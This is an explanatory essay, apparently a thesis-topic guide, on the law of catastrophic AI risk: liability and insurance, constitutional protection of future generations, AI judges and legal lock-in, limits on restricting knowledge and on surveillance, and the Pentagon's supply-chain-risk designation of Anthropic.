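Causation would still be a problem under strict liability, because victims would not have to show fault but would have to show what caused the injury. Weil concedes that strict liability fails in some cases. If one company publishes a model, foreign rivals learn from it, and a third company rushes out something dangerous in response, no court will make the first company pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports wide scholarly support for no-fault compensation when responsibility is so hard to trace. That would help the victims, but if the state pays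 for everything, developers keep the profits and lose a reason to be careful.

American doctrine is a serious obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and in the clinical trial example the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts. A statute could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the due process limit would still apply.

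The proposal can also run into insolvency, the problem it is meant to solve. A small developer could not pay the extra $1 billion. If the warning accident happened once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100, the extra award would have to be $100 billion, which hardly anyone could pay. The scheme therefore works less well when warnings are rarer, and Weil accepts that it would do badly if developers expected few of them. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, which is why the formula includes EP.

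Weil's main reply is compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough capital. This brings in a company with its own money at stake before anything has gone wrong. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws a similar lesson from nuclear power, where insurers can act almost as regulators. However, some states, including California and New York, do not let insurance cover punitive damages, so a statute would have to override those rules as well.

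Another reply, proposed on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), is to have frontier AI companies jointly cover damages that one of them cannot pay, with riskier companies paying larger shares. This would give companies a reason to monitor one another, but even the industry's combined funds are limited. Weil similarly thought that making the people behind a single system jointly liable would raise the collectable amount less than tenfold.

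Only governments could cover larger losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends the American nuclear model, in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a disaster, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. Weil objects that engineers know how to make reactors safe, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so developers should not be able to shift the worst risks to the public. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government charge developers for its cover according to their risk, and argues that this would give them a clearer signal than occasional punitive awards, with less litigation. That holds only if the government can price the risk accurately, and an official setting a premium would have to estimate the same unknown probability as Weil's jury.

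Weil was still promoting strict liability, insurance and punitive damages as a package in a February 2026 talk listed by Harvard College. The closest proposal in Congress is the draft SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's comparison. Such a rule could make it easier for victims to sue over actual harm, but it would not by itself make developers pay for risking a catastrophe that they happened to avoid.

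Liability is a promising subject for a thesis outside the United States, because most of this work assumes American law and Weil has encouraged experts in other legal systems to do the same analysis. German law, for example, has no punitive damages. A German student could ask whether compulsory insurance or a risk-based fee could serve the same purpose, and which existing statute, perhaps the one on nuclear liability, offers the best model.

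## What do the questions on institutions and constitutions ask, and how far have they been answered?

The 2021 agenda also has questions about legislatures and courts themselves, which regulation and liability leave largely unchanged. The questions are how these institutions could protect people who do not exist yet, whether AI should do some of the judging, and how much power a state may use to prevent a catastrophe.

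### Can institutions protect people who are not yet born?

In their chapter on institutional design, Winter and colleagues return to whether criminal law already covers people who raise the risk of a catastrophe. Winter used arson to explain the idea in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021). An arsonist gets extra punishment if a stranger was in the house, even if the stranger escapes unhurt, and may be punishable even if the house was empty, for taking the chance that somebody was there. Winter thinks the same logic might cover developing transformative AI without making sure that it won't go horribly wrong. Unlike arson, though, training a model isn't already a crime. Criminal courts generally can't punish conduct that no law prohibited at the time, so a legislature would probably have to create the offence first.

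A constitution can protect future generations more broadly. In *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (2021), Araujo and Koessler looked at every written national constitution and found that 81 of the 196 in force, or 41%, mentioned future generations. In their 2022 Verfassungsblog summary of the same title, they date the trend to the early 1990s, about two decades after constitutions began to cover the environment.

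Mentioning future generations in a constitution may achieve nothing, however. In the interview, Winter gives the examples of Nigeria and South Sudan, whose constitutions provide for funds for future generations that nobody ever created. Institutions that are created can disappear. Israel's parliament set up a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and didn't appoint a successor when the first term ended in 2006. Winter puts the average lifespan of a constitution at 16 years, which is too short for a clause meant to help people in the 22nd century.

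One clause that made a difference is Article 20a of Germany's constitution, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, bearing in mind its responsibility towards future generations. In *Neubauer*, in March 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court considered a climate law that set yearly emission limits only up to 2030. The judges reasoned that Germany had a limited amount of carbon left to emit, so generous limits before 2030 would force drastic cuts afterwards, and those cuts would restrict almost everything people do. Parliament responded within months by raising the 2030 target from a 55% cut in emissions to 65%.

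The complainants in this case were already alive, and they won because they could point to their own freedom in the 2030s. The court said that people not yet born have no fundamental rights at present, and that nobody can sue on Article 20a alone. This is close to Winter's best guess about strategy, which is to tie the interests of people in the distant future to rights that living people already have. That strategy does little for someone born in 2200 whose interests conflict with those of everyone alive now.

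*Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* argues that the duties constitutions already place on states can protect the future without giving rights to individuals who don't exist. A 2025 Verfassungsblog piece also warns against reading clauses like Article 20a as if each one granted a right. Nolan, in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts*, argues that poor definitions of terms such as "generations" have held back environmental cases about children and future generations. Unlike somebody who will be born in 80 years, a child can suffer harm now and bring a claim.

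Legal academics seem to want the law to protect future people more than it does. Eric Martínez and Winter report on Verfassungsblog that they surveyed over 500 of them at leading universities in the English-speaking world. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much the law protects various groups and how much it should. They wanted people living more than 100 years from now to have roughly the protection that people have today, and thought the actual level was about a third of that. The gap was larger than for any other group in the survey, including animals and people in other countries.

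About 84% of respondents thought the law could help with climate change, while 56% thought it could help with AI. They also rated environmental law as better at protecting the future than law as a whole, which is inconsistent because environmental law is part of the law. Martínez and Winter suspect the conjunction fallacy, the common mistake of judging something specific to be more likely than the general category that contains it.

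That result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the other ratings. A score of 40 for "protection" has no fixed meaning, and respondents didn't have to say what they would give up to raise it. Academics who care about future generations may also have been more likely to respond. The survey is decent evidence that a student who writes on this subject will find sympathetic readers, but it is weak evidence about what a law will do in 100 years, because legal academics have no special knowledge of that.

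Verfassungsblog's *In Dubio Pro Futura* (2022) proposes a rule that judges could apply without any new institution. When the law allows several acceptable answers, they should choose the one most favourable to humanity's future. This is easy to apply if one answer obviously raises the risk of a pandemic. The rule gives little guidance on AI, because a judge who thinks advanced AI will cure diseases and one who thinks it will kill everyone could both follow it and decide the same case in opposite ways.

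A German student could write a thesis on whether *Neubauer* helps someone who thinks the state is doing too little about catastrophic AI accidents. It may not help much. AI has no equivalent of a carbon budget, in which whatever people use today is unavailable later, so the argument about future freedom is hard to transfer. The complainant would probably have to argue that the state had failed to protect life and health. The court rejected that argument in *Neubauer* because it finds a breach only if the state has done nothing or its measures are plainly inadequate. The student would have to decide whether the EU's AI Act is enough to defeat such a claim.

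*The rise of the constitutional protection of future generations* (2025), a master's thesis on this subject, has the same title as a paper by Araújo and Koessler. The Raad van State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, cites Araújo and Koessler's paper in a footnote to its annual report for 2025.

### Could AI in courts freeze the law?

Winter and colleagues worry that an authoritarian government could build its values into a judiciary run mostly by AI, and that this judiciary would then resist change. The term for this, "technological-legal lock-in", comes from a 2019 article by Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor who thought it could also happen in a democracy where everyone means well.

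Judges in common-law countries change the law a little at a time, usually when an old rule gives a bad result in a new case. Crootof argues that translating a rule into software makes it more permanent than it was on paper. For example, engineers might train a system on past judgments, and busy judges might get used to following its recommendations. Their judgments would then become training data for the next version. Lawyers would stop bringing claims that the system predicts will fail, so judges would see fewer of the odd cases that might have changed their minds. By then the court would have paid for the system and might no longer have the staff to manage without it.

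In 1929, for example, a Scottish court rejected claims against a manufacturer by people who had found mice in their ginger beer. A system trained on such cases would surely have rejected May Donoghue's claim about a snail in hers. The House of Lords allowed her claim in 1932 by three votes to two, and much of the modern law of negligence grew out of that decision.

Winter has since written a chapter on AI judges that compares them with human judges instead of perfect ones. Winter thinks AI could already do better than human judges on equal treatment. The chapter is more mixed on transparency, because an AI system may be hard to understand, but using one can force policymakers to be explicit about trade-offs, such as how many defendants to detain to prevent one crime. Winter is most worried about judicial independence and the separation of powers. A justice minister cannot easily tell thousands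 of judges what to decide, but might be able to change one model that they all use.

There is also a good case for AI judges. Many people can't afford to go to court or have to wait years for a judgment, and two judges may treat the same facts differently. Human judges, too, can keep the law from changing, particularly if they serve for life. Software can be updated, and a modern language model can take a new statute into account as soon as someone gives it the text.

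But this reply makes Winter's problem worse. If a system is easy to update, whoever controls the updates can change the outcome of thousands of cases overnight. If it is hard to update, the law stops developing. Courts could try to manage this by controlling the updates themselves and publishing each one, but they would need engineers they trust and can afford.

The evidence is mixed too. In a 2025 experiment, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided. How sympathetic the defendant seemed swayed the judges, while the model followed precedent, and changing its instructions made no difference. This fits Crootof's fear, but the experiment used one case and an old model. Evidence from Kentucky points the other way. A 2011 law required judges there to consider a computed risk score when deciding whether to release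 defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson found that releases rose slightly, then fell back as judges returned to their old habits.

Courts are already using AI. In a UNESCO survey published in 2024, 44% of people working in justice systems said they had used tools like ChatGPT for work, and only 9% said their organisation had given them guidelines or training. In October 2025, two US federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing serious errors. These are problems of carelessness rather than lock-in, which would take years to show up.

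A student could write about who may choose the software. German judges are independent under Article 97 of the constitution, but ministries of justice run much of the courts' administration. A court in Frankfurt has tested Frauke, a program that suggests passages for judgments in passengers' claims against airlines. Could a ministry decide which passages such a program offers, or would that interfere with the judges' independence?

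### May a state restrict dangerous knowledge or watch people more closely?

Winter and colleagues ask about restricting dangerous knowledge in biology as well as in AI. For biology, they mention export controls, secrecy rules and intellectual property law as possible tools.

In the United States, the test a court applies depends on whether the law restricts speech because of its content. If it does, the government must show that it has a compelling reason and that no milder rule would work. If the law is aimed at something other than the message, the government needs only an important reason and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling reason. It is harder to say whether publishing a model is speech at all, and whether a ban would target the model's message or its function.

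American courts have already considered this question for ordinary software. In 1999 a federal appeals court sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. The court reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech but said the order targeted what the program did.

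Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, fit awkwardly into this. Supporters of open publication can argue that researchers need the weights to check a developer's claims, and that requiring a licence before publication is the kind of censorship American courts distrust most. Supporters of restrictions can reply that nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea, and that anyone who downloads them can run the model straight away. The reply seems right about weights but is much less convincing about a paper that explains how to train a dangerous model, because papers are meant to be read.

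A restriction also has to work. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. A ban on publishing a model's weights would face the same objection if a developer abroad had already released a comparable model.

German courts would spend less time on whether model weights count as speech. The constitution protects scientific research without stating any limits, so the legislature can restrict it only to protect something else of constitutional rank, such as human life. The restriction must also be suitable, necessary and proportionate. That makes it easier to argue for a narrow ban, but the government would still need evidence of the danger.

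Surveillance raises the same problem about evidence. Winter and colleagues ask about constitutional limits on surveillance and when more of it might be justified to reduce other risks. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that if technology ever let small groups destroy civilisation, states might have to watch everyone to prevent it. But the same system could help a future government impose the permanent repression that Winter and colleagues also warn about.

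Germany's constitutional court has rejected a milder version of Bostrom's argument. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched the records of millions of people for hidden terrorists by looking for men of a certain age, religion and background. They apparently found no terrorists. In 2006 the court ruled that such a search required facts pointing to a concrete danger, not just a general threat. Arguments about existential risk usually have the form the court rejected, a small probability of enormous harm with no particular suspect.

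Supervising AI companies is easier to justify than watching the whole population, but companies have rights too. In 2015 the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show police their guest records on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The justices recognised an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining. A student of American law could ask whether Congress can bring frontier AI under that exception. The answer would affect the SAFE AI Act's plan to put government evaluators inside AI companies, because without the exception the companies might be able to demand a warrant or a hearing before handing over records.

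### When should governments control AI developers, and what protects developers from them?

Winter and colleagues ask what defences exist where government control of AI would be undesirable. They also ask when it would be better for governments not to know about advanced AI. That question is now moot, because the US government gets early access to top models.

American lawyers traditionally start with the steel seizure case of 1952. President Truman took over the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not do this without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to take over an AI company would therefore need a statute. But governments have other ways to pressure a company that sells to them.

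The Pentagon used one of these on Anthropic when it designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

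By contrast, a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling stood as of mid-November.

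The majority's reason could apply to almost any company that runs its own models, since most can update or restrict what they sell. It also counts against developers keeping influence over their models. A safety regulator would want them to keep that influence so they can fix a model that turns out to be dangerous.

Still, the government has a point. The military can't easily rely on a supplier that might switch off a system or change how it works during a war, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the United States fights. If the Pentagon had just bought its AI elsewhere, there would be much less to complain about. A designation goes further, because it marks the company as a danger and can cost it business with other contractors.

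The law protects contractors against retaliation, but the protection depends on the officials' motive. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that the government generally may not stop doing business with a contractor because of what the contractor has said. Under an older precedent, though, officials can defend themselves by proving that they would have done the same thing anyway. A developer has a good chance of winning if officials' emails reveal that they were retaliating, but a much worse one if the officials wrote only about national security, even if their real motive was the same.

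Congress could set limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance by statute, which would be better than leaving them to a sales contract because a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

A student of American constitutional law could write a good thesis on the two rulings, comparing how far each court trusted the government's account of the security risk, but the appeal may change while the student is writing. A safer topic is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize certain government orders. The student could ask whether the president can use it to make a developer supply a model without the restrictions the developer places on every other customer.
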